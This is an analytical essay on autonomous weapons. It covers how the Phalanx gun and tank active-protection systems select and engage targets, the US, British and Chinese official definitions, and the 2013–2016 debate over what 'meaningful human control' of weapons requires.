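### The Phalanx gun, from detection to ceasefire

Close-in guns pose a different problem because the crew is present but has very little time. The American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, combines radars, a computer and a 20-millimetre rotary gun in one mounting. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* calls it the most numerous close-in weapon in the world, and Scharre and Horowitz counted 25 navies that use it. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, calls such systems a ship's final protection when a threat is "seconds from impact".

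People decide long in advance whether the gun can fire at all. An undated US Navy training slide, *Weapon Posture 3*, describes the most restrictive setting and recommends it for a ship in its home port. The crew removes the firing devices and the commanding officer keeps them, and getting the weapons ready again may take several hours. In the highest-readiness setting, described on a companion slide, *Weapon Posture 1*, the devices are in place and the commander may allow automatic tracking and engagement, but operators still have to take some steps before any weapon can fire.

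The crew also chooses between manual and automatic mode, either at a panel beside the gun's equipment or at one in the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the ship's sensors and weapons. In both modes the radar searches and the computer evaluates what it finds.

Boulanin and Verbruggen list the three checks that make up the evaluation. The computer establishes whether the object is coming closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a lower and an upper limit, both of which the crew can adjust. An airliner climbing away fails the first check, and a jet crossing a few kilometres ahead of the ship fails the second. If several objects pass all three checks, close-in systems generally engage the one that poses the most immediate threat.

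In manual mode the computer then recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode the computer opens fire without waiting for an operator. The radar continues to track the target, and the computer assesses whether the burst has destroyed it, ceases fire and searches for the next one. In automatic mode, a person sets the speed limits and decides when to turn the mode on, while the computer decides which object to shoot and when to start and stop firing.

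A supervisor can break off an engagement with a manual override. Naval gunnery in general has several orders for stopping fire. According to *Gunnery Officer*, a US Navy training text, "cease fire" stops the shooting and drops the firing solution (the calculation of where to aim), although tracking continues. "Check fire" stops the shooting but keeps the solution, so the crew can resume at once.

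None of the three checks establishes whose aircraft or missile it is, and close-in systems seldom have an identification signal, so a friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship could pass all three. The crew has to prevent this by keeping friendly aircraft clear or switching out of automatic mode while they are near. Operators of larger air-defence systems usually update them during an operation with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, and use these paths to mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

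A later version of the Phalanx can also use an infrared camera to fire at small boats and at slow or hovering aircraft. This target profile is closer to that of civilian objects, because fishing boats and rescue helicopters are also slow. The version that protects bases on land engages only projectiles in the air. SIPRI's researchers think this is because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher on land.

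### The time budget for an incoming missile

A rough calculation shows why crews switch to automatic mode. Let the radar detect a missile at a distance R, and let the missile approach at a speed v. The first rounds have to meet it at a distance D from the ship, which leaves some room for further hits. Rounds leave the gun at a speed u and take D/u to get there. The computer needs a time m to establish a track and evaluate it. The time left for a person to approve the shot is then

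t = (R − D)/v − D/u − m

Phalanx ammunition has a muzzle velocity of 1,113 metres a second, according to NavWeaps. For illustration, assume that D is 1,500 metres, that the rounds don't slow down, and that the computer needs three seconds. The British Rapier missile system takes six seconds from detection to launch, so three seconds is quick, and a quicker computer leaves more time for the person.

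| Speed of the missile | Detected at 6 km | Detected at 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | 10.7 seconds | 24.0 seconds |
| 600 m/s | 3.2 seconds | 9.8 seconds |
| 900 m/s | 0.7 seconds | 5.1 seconds |

For a missile that travels at 300 metres a second and is picked up by radar at six kilometres, the calculation is 4,500/300, or 15 seconds, minus 1.3 seconds for the flight of the rounds and 3 seconds for the computer. That leaves the operator almost eleven seconds to read the display and press the button. If the missile is three times as fast, he has less than a second, which is too little time to make a judgement. If four of the slower missiles arrive together and he must approve each one separately, he has under three seconds for each.

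Scharre and Horowitz argue that people could not approve each shot in time. This is true for fast missiles, late detection and large salvos, but in other cases in the table a person has time to decide. Automatic mode guards against the worst case, because a crew cannot know in advance which kind of attack is coming. Navies can also restrict its use. On American Aegis warships, which have longer-range missile defences, crews use the fully automatic mode only to defend the ship itself against anti-ship cruise missiles.

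The calculation also shows that a supervisor can do little once the gun has opened fire. The slower missile covers the distance from 1,500 to 500 metres from the ship in 3.3 seconds, and the fastest in 1.1. If the object is not a missile, the supervisor has to notice and stop the gun within that time. His useful decisions come earlier, when he allows automatic mode, or later, when he switches it off after a first mistake.

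It is also uncertain how much human approval adds when there is time for it. An operator who sees only the computer's recommendation has no separate evidence, so his approval adds little. He adds more if he has heard a radio call or knows that a friendly helicopter is due back. People can also misread good information, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A strict standard that accepted manual mode and rejected automatic mode would therefore improve firing decisions only if operators had enough time and information to judge the target.

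### Active protection systems on tanks

Tanks face the same problem at much shorter distances. An active protection system detects an incoming rocket or missile with radar, infrared or ultraviolet sensors, assesses its speed and path, and fires rockets or a blast of pellets at it. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 models, the oldest from 1978. Seven were in use, and all 17 detected and selected targets without human help.

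These systems react far faster than a person can. According to a US congressional report, a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away. At an assumed speed of 300 metres a second, the missile would cover that distance in about 1.3 seconds. One German system reacts in less than a millisecond, which would let it stop a missile fired from very close by.

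The crew of a manned vehicle can override the system or shut it down, but not in time to affect a particular shot, so in effect they control only whether it is on. With Drozd, the earliest Soviet model, they also controlled where it could fire, because it covered only the 60 degrees in front of the turret and the crew had to turn the turret to protect another side. On an unmanned vehicle, Israel's Trophy system shuts down if the link to the remote operator fails.

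These systems seldom raise a problem of distinction, because a rocket flying at a tank is a military objective by nature. The danger is to people nearby, because many of the systems fire explosive rounds that can hit civilians in the street or the infantry who often walk beside tanks, especially in towns. The US military pioneered the technology, but by 2017 it had never formally acquired such a system, partly because of this risk. Israel used Trophy in Gaza in 2014, reportedly without causing civilian casualties, but armies have rarely used these systems in combat and have published almost nothing about their rules for using them.

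The commander applies the law when he decides to drive down a particular street with the system on. He has to consider how many people are within reach of the blast, and that a rocket might kill his own crew if the system is off. He can't make that judgement again for each rocket. A standard that requires a person to judge each target at the time of attack would therefore forbid active protection altogether. But one that requires informed limits on where and when the system is on could allow it on an open plain and restrict it in a crowded town.

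Users of sentry guns, which armies and border forces place along perimeters, seem to want human control when the targets are people. The South Korean Super aEgis II can detect a human-sized target at three kilometres in daylight, but it relies mainly on heat and movement, which do not distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, first designed it to find, warn and shoot people without an operator. Prospective buyers reportedly worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire. DODAAM said all its customers had chosen that mode. The claim is the company's own, but it fits the general pattern of automatic fire at rockets and missiles and human approval for fire at people.

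### How many countries have such systems

Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised automatic defences in 2015, but the count mixes countries that use such systems with countries still developing them. They write in one place that 30 nations "use" these defences, and in another that these nations "employ or have in development at least one system of this type". Their appendix lists examples of air defences and tank protection from public sources, with the manufacturer, date of introduction and operating countries for each system. The only South African entry is a tank system that was not due until 2015 and had no confirmed buyer.

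SIPRI's dataset is larger and has a different purpose. In April 2017 it held 381 military systems with some autonomous function, of which 175 were armed, 195 unarmed and 11 unclear. The researchers concentrated on the largest arms-producing countries and used trade guides, news reports, company websites, interviews and YouTube videos. They tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded how reliable the information was. They left out guided munitions, so the dataset does not show how many countries have lock-on-after-launch missiles.

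From these data Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that at least 89 countries had automatic air-defence systems, and that 63 of them had more than one type. Ten countries had tank protection systems. Only four loitering weapons in use, all Israeli, could find and attack targets entirely on their own. Two years earlier, Scharre and Horowitz had found only one, the Harpy. Two of the four date from 2016, but the Harop dates from 2005, so the difference reflects both new weapons and a different classification.

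The count rose from 30 to 89 countries mostly because the definitions differ. Scharre and Horowitz counted countries with defences that select and engage targets under supervision. SIPRI's map of 89 countries covers "automatic" and "semi-automatic" air defences, and the oldest model still in use on its list is the Soviet S-75 missile system of 1957. The figure of 89 therefore can't be taken as the number of countries whose guns or missiles fire without approval. Both counts also cover only what countries own, not how often crews switch on automatic mode, which is what a control standard would regulate.

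## Official definitions that leave existing weapons out, 2011 to 2023

A government can accept a strict rule for autonomous weapons and still keep the mines, homing missiles and close-in guns it already owns if it defines autonomous weapons to exclude them or expressly permits them. Britain adopted a definition that works more or less this way in 2011, the United States in 2012 and China in 2018.

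Seven weapons serve as test cases for how much such a definition covers. Six exist: an anti-personnel mine, an anti-vehicle mine that destroys itself, a missile that locks on before launch, a missile that locks on after launch, a close-in gun in automatic mode, and a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars. The seventh is a hypothetical weapon that learns while in use and hunts people through a city. Hardly anyone wants to ban the missile that locks on before launch, and a rule that allowed the seventh weapon would do very little.

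### The US directive and mines

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, after weapon designers had asked how much autonomy the department would allow. The directive binds only the American military, and a revised version replaced it in January 2023. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the first version. Michael Horowitz, later his co-author, headed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the second came out. Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense, and Human Rights Watch agreed that it did not radically change the original.

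Under both versions, a weapon that selects and engages its own targets after activation is autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. The 2023 text drops the word "human" before "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

A mine fits this definition because nobody intervenes between its arming and its explosion. Both versions still exclude mines by name, along with unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand, and neither gives a reason. Treaties already restrict mines, which is an argument for leaving them out, but the directive does not define "mine" or limit how sophisticated one may be. The exclusion therefore covers the CAPTOR, which CNAS classes as an autonomous weapon, and would also cover a future mine that learned to select its own targets.

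### Homing missiles as semi-autonomous weapons

The directive puts homing missiles in a separate class, semi-autonomous weapons, which should engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon's other functions may be automated. A missile that locks on before launch easily meets this definition.

A missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous only if its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's view when it switches on are those the operator selected. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a fresh radar contact 50 kilometres away, and autonomous when a crew fires it into a shipping lane on an old report. The condition sets no minimum probability, so a crew that uses the best available procedure meets it even if there is still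 a one in three chance that the missile will find a different ship.

The 2012 text did not define "specific target group", so an official could have argued that all the enemy radars in a valley were one group. In 2023 the Department of Defense defined the term as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class or a particular model of tank does not count, so a Harpy looking for any radar of a certain type is clearly autonomous.

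The two versions also differ on what an armed drone may do when it loses its radio link. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be unable to select new targets after losing the link. The 2023 text drops that requirement, but its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any system with a mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. So a drone that begins to choose targets when the enemy jams it would need extra approval.

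### Supervised defences

The directive's main safeguard is an extra approval that three senior officials must give before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts some autonomous weapons, chiefly operator-supervised defences that protect crewed ships and vehicles, or installations with people in them, from sudden or massed attack.

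The Phalanx in automatic mode meets every part of this exemption. It protects a crewed ship against missiles that arrive too fast or in too great a number, and a supervisor can break off the engagement. An active protection system on a crewed tank also qualifies. A sentry gun that selects people does not, because the 2012 text forbade "selecting humans as targets" under the exemption and the 2023 text limits it to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. Both wordings still allow a weapon to attack crewed equipment, such as an aircraft, and kill the people inside.

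In 2023 the department widened the exemption to cover networked defences stationed away from the base they protect, and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Saving a crew is a strong reason to let a gun fire without approval for each shot, but that reason does not apply to uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The directive does not specify how many seconds a supervisor needs to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage.

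### Human judgment and the senior review

Weapons of every class under the directive must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Neither version defines "appropriate". CNAS points out that the directive does not require a person in the loop or on the loop. It does require a weapon to finish its engagements within a time frame that matches the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask for further input. The 2023 text requires the geographic area to match those intentions too. A commander who sent a radar-hunting munition into a set area for two hours might therefore meet the human judgment requirement without knowing of any particular radar.

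The effect of these words depends largely on how strictly the three officials apply them, and outsiders have little evidence of that. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, which Human Rights Watch cites, found no known case of a weapon going through this review. In January 2023 an unnamed official declined to comment on individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. In 2012 the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, although another paragraph still requires a legal review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

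The directive does not ban any type of weapon, though Lawfare describes a widespread belief inside and outside the department that it does. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. The Arms Control Association observed that clearer requirements for approval can also show how to get it.

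In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update to reflect advances in AI, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions. No report of a new text had appeared by early December 2026.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The directive classes a close-in gun in automatic mode as autonomous, so the official's statement can be true only if the gun's computer does not count as AI.

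### The British definition of 2011

The British Ministry of Defence set a much higher threshold in 2011, in the doctrine note that discussed a hypothetical aircraft firing on the basis of its own sensors. The note described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action based on that understanding. The system's overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be. Under the note, a machine that only followed rules was automated rather than autonomous, however complex the rules were.

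All six existing weapons follow rules, and none needs to understand why a commander wants the target destroyed. The imagined aircraft might not need to either, so it could search for tanks and fire at them without being autonomous under the ministry's definition.

A weapon that learns is harder to classify. Software can learn to recognise people and shoot at them without understanding a commander's purpose, so its maker could call it automated rather than autonomous. Software that understands such a purpose seemed remote in 2011. It seems less so now that software can act on instructions in ordinary language, but following an instruction may not amount to understanding it. Armies also have little use for a weapon whose individual actions they cannot predict. A government would therefore give up almost nothing by promising never to field autonomous weapons in this sense of the term.

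### The Chinese definition of 2018

In April 2018, China submitted a working paper to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the forum in which states discuss autonomous weapons. The paper listed five basic characteristics of these weapons: they are lethal, they carry out the whole task without human intervention or control, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

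Of the six existing weapons, the anti-personnel mine comes closest to meeting the definition. It is lethal, operates without human intervention, has no accessible off switch, and explodes under anyone who steps on it. It falls outside the definition because it does not learn. The Harpy does not learn either, and it attacks only radars.

The hypothetical weapon learns, but it falls outside the definition if its maker adds a working stop button or programs it to spare some people. If the maker does neither, the weapon strikes people indiscriminately, which the rule of distinction already forbids. New law based on this definition would therefore cover only weapons that are already illegal. But China's paper says that the characteristics should "include but not be limited to" these five. That could mean that a weapon needs more features to qualify, or that the five are only typical, in which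 case the definition has no clear boundary.

| Test weapon | US directive, 2023 | British definition, 2011 | Chinese definition, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Excluded by name | Not caught | Not caught |
| Self-destructing anti-vehicle mine | Excluded by name | Not caught | Not caught |
| Missile, lock-on before launch | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Not caught | Not caught |
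| Missile, lock-on after launch | Semi-autonomous if the launch procedures meet the condition | Not caught | Not caught |
| Close-in gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, exempt from senior review | Not caught | Not caught |
| Loitering anti-radar munition | Autonomous, needs senior review | Not caught | Not caught |
| Learning weapon that hunts people | Autonomous, needs senior review, unless an operator has selected a specific group | Caught only if it understands intent | Caught only if it cannot be stopped and kills indiscriminately |

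A survey by the researcher Heather Roff supports the criticism that definitions with high thresholds cover almost no real weapons. Roff assessed 284 deployed systems from five large arms-exporting countries on about 20 capabilities (Conn 2016, *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*). Most "smart" weapons scored high on moving by themselves and identifying targets. Few, if any, could set goals and plan, the abilities closest to the British definition.

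### Hunting weapons under a semi-autonomous label

The US definitions cover more existing weapons, but they depend on what it means for a person to "select" a target. Roff asked whether the word means anything more than "detect". In 2012 the department defined target selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", and in 2023 as the "identification" of a target for engagement. The newer wording does little to settle her question, since the directive also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify potential targets.

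Mark Gubrud, a physicist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, made this point in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* using the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which was then entering production (Gubrud 2015). According to his account of the manufacturer's video, the missile can steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship among others and plan its final approach, all without contact with a person. The Pentagon confirmed to a *New York Times* reporter that it classed the weapon as semi-autonomous, so the missile needed no senior review.

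Gubrud argued that the missile has to make a decision when it meets an unknown ship. Its computer scores how well the sensor data match the target profile, and it attacks if the score passes a threshold. That threshold has to be set below certainty, because otherwise the missile would never attack. The crew may have chosen one ship, but the missile acts on its own estimate of which ship that is.

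Under the 2023 definition of a specific target group, an operator cannot name "any cruiser" as the selected target, but a missile that searches for one particular fleet can still be labelled semi-autonomous. The label might also cover a weapon used in a city, where an operator could select the members of one militia unit as the group and leave the weapon to identify them. The directive's examples are aircraft, tanks and ships, so officials might reject this reading, but the definition does not exclude people. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which favours restrictions, wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the 2012 version "basically green-lights" development.

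### Gubrud's answer to "everybody's already got the weapons"

According to Gubrud, opponents of a ban tend to object first that autonomous weapons can't be defined, then that a ban couldn't be verified, and finally that "it's too late; everybody's already got the weapons". He agreed that such weapons already exist, because he considered a weapon autonomous whenever it completes an engagement without further human intervention, which includes missiles that lock on after launch. Scharre and Horowitz remarked that so broad a definition makes the debate a fuss about nothing, and Gubrud replied that "the fuss is not about the past, it is about the future".

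He thought an arms race could be prevented without banning every existing autonomous weapon. States could exempt old weapons as a group, much as a gun law might exempt antiques, but he preferred a treaty that described each permitted class and set its limits. The treaty could leave out land mines because other treaties cover them. It could allow automatic defences that had human supervision, a limited range and no ability to return fire at the attacker. For weapons that still needed a person to approve each engagement, an encrypted record of the decision and the data behind it could help inspectors verify that control.

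Gubrud would ban hunting weapons such as the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, or strictly limit them if states insisted on keeping some. He would also forbid autonomous systems from searching for a general class of target, which rules out both the Harpy and the learning weapon. His proposal therefore allows most accepted weapons and still bans the seventh, without claiming that a homing missile is under full human control.

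Gubrud's treaty and the Pentagon's directive both rely on exemptions. The treaty would forbid a new missile that searches for its target unless states had agreed to permit its class, while the directive exempts the missile from senior review if officials decide that it is semi-autonomous. Gubrud's approach is harder to evade, but states would have to bargain over the list of permitted classes, and those that own Harpies or long-range missiles would want them on it. He accepted this, writing that drawing a line somewhere matters more than where it falls.

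Exempting weapons because they are old can also produce bad results. An older anti-ship missile that attacks the first large radar return might stay legal while a newer one that can tell a warship from a cruise liner became illegal. The states that wrote the cluster munitions treaty avoided this problem by basing exemptions on a munition's features, whatever its age.

### The case for exempting weapons in service

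Defenders of the American approach argue that policy should deal with what is new. CNAS holds that homing weapons have proved effective, reliable and safe over eight decades, and that the risk of an unintended engagement rises when a weapon chooses targets nobody has designated. In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), Cook, an American military lawyer who favours a stronger control standard, also considers homing weapons uncontroversial and finds that the dispute is almost entirely about target selection. If they are right, reviewing every homing missile would take officials' time away from the weapons that need review.

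Semi-autonomous missiles and supervised guns are exempt from the senior review, but the directive still requires testing, training, a legal review and appropriate human judgment for them. Only mines and the other excluded munitions are exempt from all of these requirements, and the law of armed conflict still applies to those.

Another advantage of an explicit list is that officials can use it. The 2023 directive includes a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an operator supervises the weapon and whether it defends a crewed platform. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that the US definitions are imprecise because one weapon can fit several of them, depending on its mode. The 2023 directive partly addresses this objection by requiring senior review for systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless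 an exemption applies.

The list is less useful for a weapon its drafters did not foresee, because it names the weapons the department accepts without giving a common reason for accepting them. In 2023 the department could add the defence of uncrewed boats without showing that a supervisor has as much control there as on a crewed ship. An official considering the next request could see from the list that the department had allowed this, but not how much human control the next weapon needs.

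## The first control standards and the objection from existing weapons, 2013 to 2015

A list of exempt weapons does not give officials a general reason for accepting one weapon and rejecting another. Campaigners tried to supply such a reason by defining human control over an attack. Article 36 published its definition in April 2013, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published a stricter one in May 2014. Two American analysts answered with a looser one in March 2015.

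### Article 36's three requirements

When Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", it named information, action and accountability as requirements. The operator and the people planning the attack must have adequate information about the target area, why any specific object was proposed as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there. An operator must start the attack by "a positive action". Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Article 36 added that the requirements were "not necessarily limited to" these three, so a weapon could meet all of them and still be unacceptable.

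In November 2013, Article 36 was already using the example of an operator who only presses a button when a light comes on. He takes a positive action, and a court could perhaps hold him accountable, but he lacks the information the standard requires. The standard's force therefore comes mostly from its information requirement, especially the word "adequate", which Article 36 did not define.

The standard applies to each attack rather than to each target. A captain who fires four missiles at a convoy he has been tracking makes one decision about one attack. If he releases a weapon that searches for a day and strikes three times, he fails the standard, because he may know nothing about the circumstances of the later strikes. The standard is looser than one that requires a judgement on every target, but stricter than one that requires only an informed decision to launch.

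Article 36 wrote this with existing weapons in mind. It named the Phalanx gun and the SMArt artillery shell as systems that already attack when their sensors find certain indicators. It explained that people defend these weapons as lawful because the operator understands what the sensor responds to and controls where or for how long the weapon is switched on. Article 36 did not reject that defence, but it complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how narrow the indicators, the area or the time had to be. It feared a "slippery slope" towards weapons under less and less control. Diplomats took up limits of this kind in earnest after 2016. In a press release, *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots*, Article 36 also conceded that in some deployed systems "the weapon makes the final choice of target". The campaigners worried about giving such systems greater freedom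 of movement.

The British government accepted a weaker standard. In June 2013 the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told Parliament that a few defensive systems could operate in automatic mode, but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). He also promised that British weapons would always be under human control. These statements are consistent only if setting the parameters can count as control, which Article 36 had denied two months earlier.

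### The three minimum standards of 2014

More than eighty states sent representatives to the CCW's first expert meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014. In a paper for the meeting, Article 36 (2014) argued that people already expect human control over when, where and how weapons are used, and over their effects, and that existing law implies the same expectation. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group whose members included Gubrud and some of Article 36's staff, went further and listed what it called the minimum necessary standards for meaningful control.

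Under the committee's first standard, a commander or operator must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and must be able to notice and react to any change since the attack was planned. The second requires "active cognitive participation in the attack", with enough time to think about what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental effects are likely. The third requires "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack".

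The committee asked for full awareness where Article 36 had asked for adequate information, and it wanted that awareness to continue after the planning stage. The standard is strict because it also requires time to deliberate about the target. The supervisor of a Phalanx gun in automatic mode can abort an engagement, but the gun may open fire before he has time to identify the target.

### The reply from the sling and the catapult

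Paul Scharre, then a project director at CNAS, answered two months later that the committee had described an idealised form of control. If states adopted its definition and read it strictly, he wrote, they would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult". He found the definition hard to take seriously as a minimum when so many weapons "to which no one presently objects" fell short of it. He suggested starting from existing weapons and asking how autonomous weapons differ and why the difference matters. His own answer was that a machine, rather than a person, selects the specific target. By that test he counted only two existing weapons as fully autonomous, the Harpy and the PMK-2 mine, which releases a torpedo much as the CAPTOR does.

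Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, raised this objection to two of the committee's standards. They wrote that armies have lacked perfect, real-time awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and that only modern weapons have made it possible to retarget or abort a projectile in flight. The committee's requirements would therefore "arguably outlaw whole classes of weapons dating back to the sling and stone".

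The sling is not a very good example for this objection. A slinger can see the person he is aiming at, and his stone is in the air for only a couple of seconds. He can also stop after one throw, so if "the attack" means the whole series of throws, he can suspend it at once. The objection is much stronger for a missile such as the HARM, which flies for several minutes and which the person who fired it may be unable to recall. It also applies to the demand for "full" awareness, which nobody in a war has. The committee could have avoided much of the criticism by asking for adequate awareness and for a means of aborting wherever feasible, but its standard would then have been close to Article 36's.

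Horowitz and Scharre argued that a definition of human control must not rule out weapons in uncontroversial use, some of which make civilian casualties less likely. They reasoned that states would not adopt a definition that did so, and that it would probably miss what is new about autonomous weapons. Neither reason shows that such a definition is wrong. States have refused sound rules before, and a definition has to isolate what is new only if that is its purpose. The committee could reply that it was describing control in general, and that many older weapons had never allowed much of it.

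### Horowitz and Scharre's three components

Before proposing their own standard, Horowitz and Scharre asked what a requirement of meaningful human control should achieve, and found three concerns in the literature. The first is that nobody may be accountable if a weapon malfunctions and hits something that nobody chose. The second is that machines are not moral agents, so people need to keep moral responsibility for the use of force. The third is that a weapon that is lawful when it works may still be unsafe, because a fault could lead it to attack many wrong targets.

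They then looked at how people control weapons today, using five kinds of engagement:

- **On the ground,** a commander may have time to deliberate before he sends a squad into a building, while the soldiers who enter have fractions of a second to tell a combatant from a civilian.
- **Between aircraft,** a pilot firing beyond visual range has seconds to decide and gets all his information from sensors and computers.
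- **From the air against the ground,** lawyers, staff and commanders may have chosen a fixed target in advance, so that the pilot only carries out the strike. In other cases the pilot decides alone or a controller on the ground decides.
- **At sea,** commanders rely on computers to find and identify targets and to guide the missile or torpedo.
- **With supervised automatic defences,** people set the rules of engagement, switch the system on and watch it, but do not approve each shot.

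They derived three components from what these cases have in common. Operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons". Operators have "sufficient information" about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure they are acting lawfully. Designers and trainers do enough testing and instruction beforehand to give operators effective control over the weapon's use.

The third component replaces the power to abort, which Horowitz and Scharre thought was neither feasible nor precedented as a general requirement. In their view, someone who fires a missile he cannot recall still controls it if he understands how it will behave and what its limits are. They endorsed Article 36's word "adequate" and defined adequate information as enough for an informed decision about whether the action is lawful. An operator may also rely on other people's decisions, as a pilot does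 when a planning staff has picked the target.

The five cases include neither mines nor the Harpy. In each of the five, someone chose the target before the shot or was watching when the weapon fired, and nobody does either with a mine. Scharre and Horowitz had discussed mines in their other paper only a month before, so they had not overlooked them. They may have left mines out because they wanted uncontroversial practices, and anti-personnel mines are controversial. But anti-vehicle mines are lawful and widely held, and a standard derived from accepted practice depends on which practices are included.

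### The objection in four premises

The critics' complaint about strict standards and the campaigners' complaint about loose ones fit together into a single argument:

1. A control standard either requires a person to judge each target at the time of attack or it does not.
2. If it does, it condemns weapons that armies have long used and that people accept.
3. The acceptability of those weapons is a fixed point, meaning that a standard which condemns them is thereby shown to be mistaken.
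4. If it does not, nothing in the standard excludes dangerous new weapons.

Every control standard therefore either is mistaken or fails to exclude dangerous new weapons. Premises 2 and 3 come from Scharre and Horowitz. Article 36 came close to premise 4 when it wrote that people will always set some parameters of a weapon's mission. A standard that counts this as control will accept any weapon.

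Nobody can reject premise 1, because a standard must either contain the requirement or lack it. Gubrud rejects premise 2. His treaty sets a strict rule and lists the accepted weapons as exceptions, much as the Pentagon's directive lists exceptions to its senior review. Some writers reject premise 3 because they think accidents with air-defence systems show that accepted weapons are poorly controlled. Article 36 rejects premise 4, as do Horowitz and Scharre, because they think a standard can exclude something important without requiring a judgement on each target. The diplomats who later proposed limits on time, area and targets reject it too. The ICRC also came to favour such limits, but it added outright bans on some weapons, so its proposals do not depend on a control standard alone.

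### Crootof's argument that the weapons are already here

The lawyer Rebecca Crootof made the fullest case for something like premise 3. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), she defined an autonomous weapon as one that can independently select and engage targets "based on conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". An ordinary land mine is merely automated on this definition, because it reacts to a trigger. A mine would be autonomous if it processed the pressure on its sensor to determine whether a child or a tank had caused it, and exploded or not based on the result. Crootof admitted that critics could, with some justification, call this distinction arbitrary.

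She judges whether a weapon is autonomous by what it can do, regardless of how a crew uses it. She compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner with one mode that cleans a spot its owner has chosen and another that finds its own way around the room. The cleaner remains autonomous even if its owner only uses the first mode. By the same reasoning, the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon even when a crew keeps it in manual mode. The Harpy, the PMK-2 and the South Korean sentry guns are also autonomous weapons by this standard. She would add the Brimstone missile if its operator gives it a type of target instead of a particular one.

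She concluded that autonomous weapons as a class could not be inherently unlawful, because armies were using these weapons lawfully and with little criticism. She also concluded that a complete ban would probably fail, because states would not give up lawful and uniquely effective weapons. Of eight features that she thought made weapons bans succeed, only the engagement of campaigners clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. She recommended regulation instead.

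The legal conclusion refutes the claim that no autonomous weapon can ever comply with the law, since one lawful example is enough, but it establishes little more. Crootof herself thought a better argument against the weapons would focus on whether they can tell an active combatant from a wounded one, and she noted that this affects only weapons aimed at people. The Phalanx fires at missiles and aircraft, so its record provides no evidence about a machine that hunts soldiers in a city.

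Her evidence that states accept these weapons is mostly the absence of criticism, which is hard to interpret. She also reported a nearly universal consensus that autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Governments had known about the Phalanx for decades and tolerated it, but if hardly anyone thought of it as an autonomous weapon, they had accepted it as a gun that protects ships and had not considered whether machines in general should be allowed to select targets.

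A year later, Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, gave a better reason for keeping accepted weapons. She imagined a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a piloted bomber. The munition keeps the attacker's own troops further away, and its accuracy often lets them use less force, which spares civilians. A control standard that made the commander send the bomber would increase the harm on both sides. She proposed that the existing rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions should act as a floor, so that states would reject any reading of meaningful human control that puts soldiers and civilians at greater risk. This argument supports keeping guided weapons because they save lives, whether or not people accept them, so it does not justify keeping an accepted weapon that saves no civilians.

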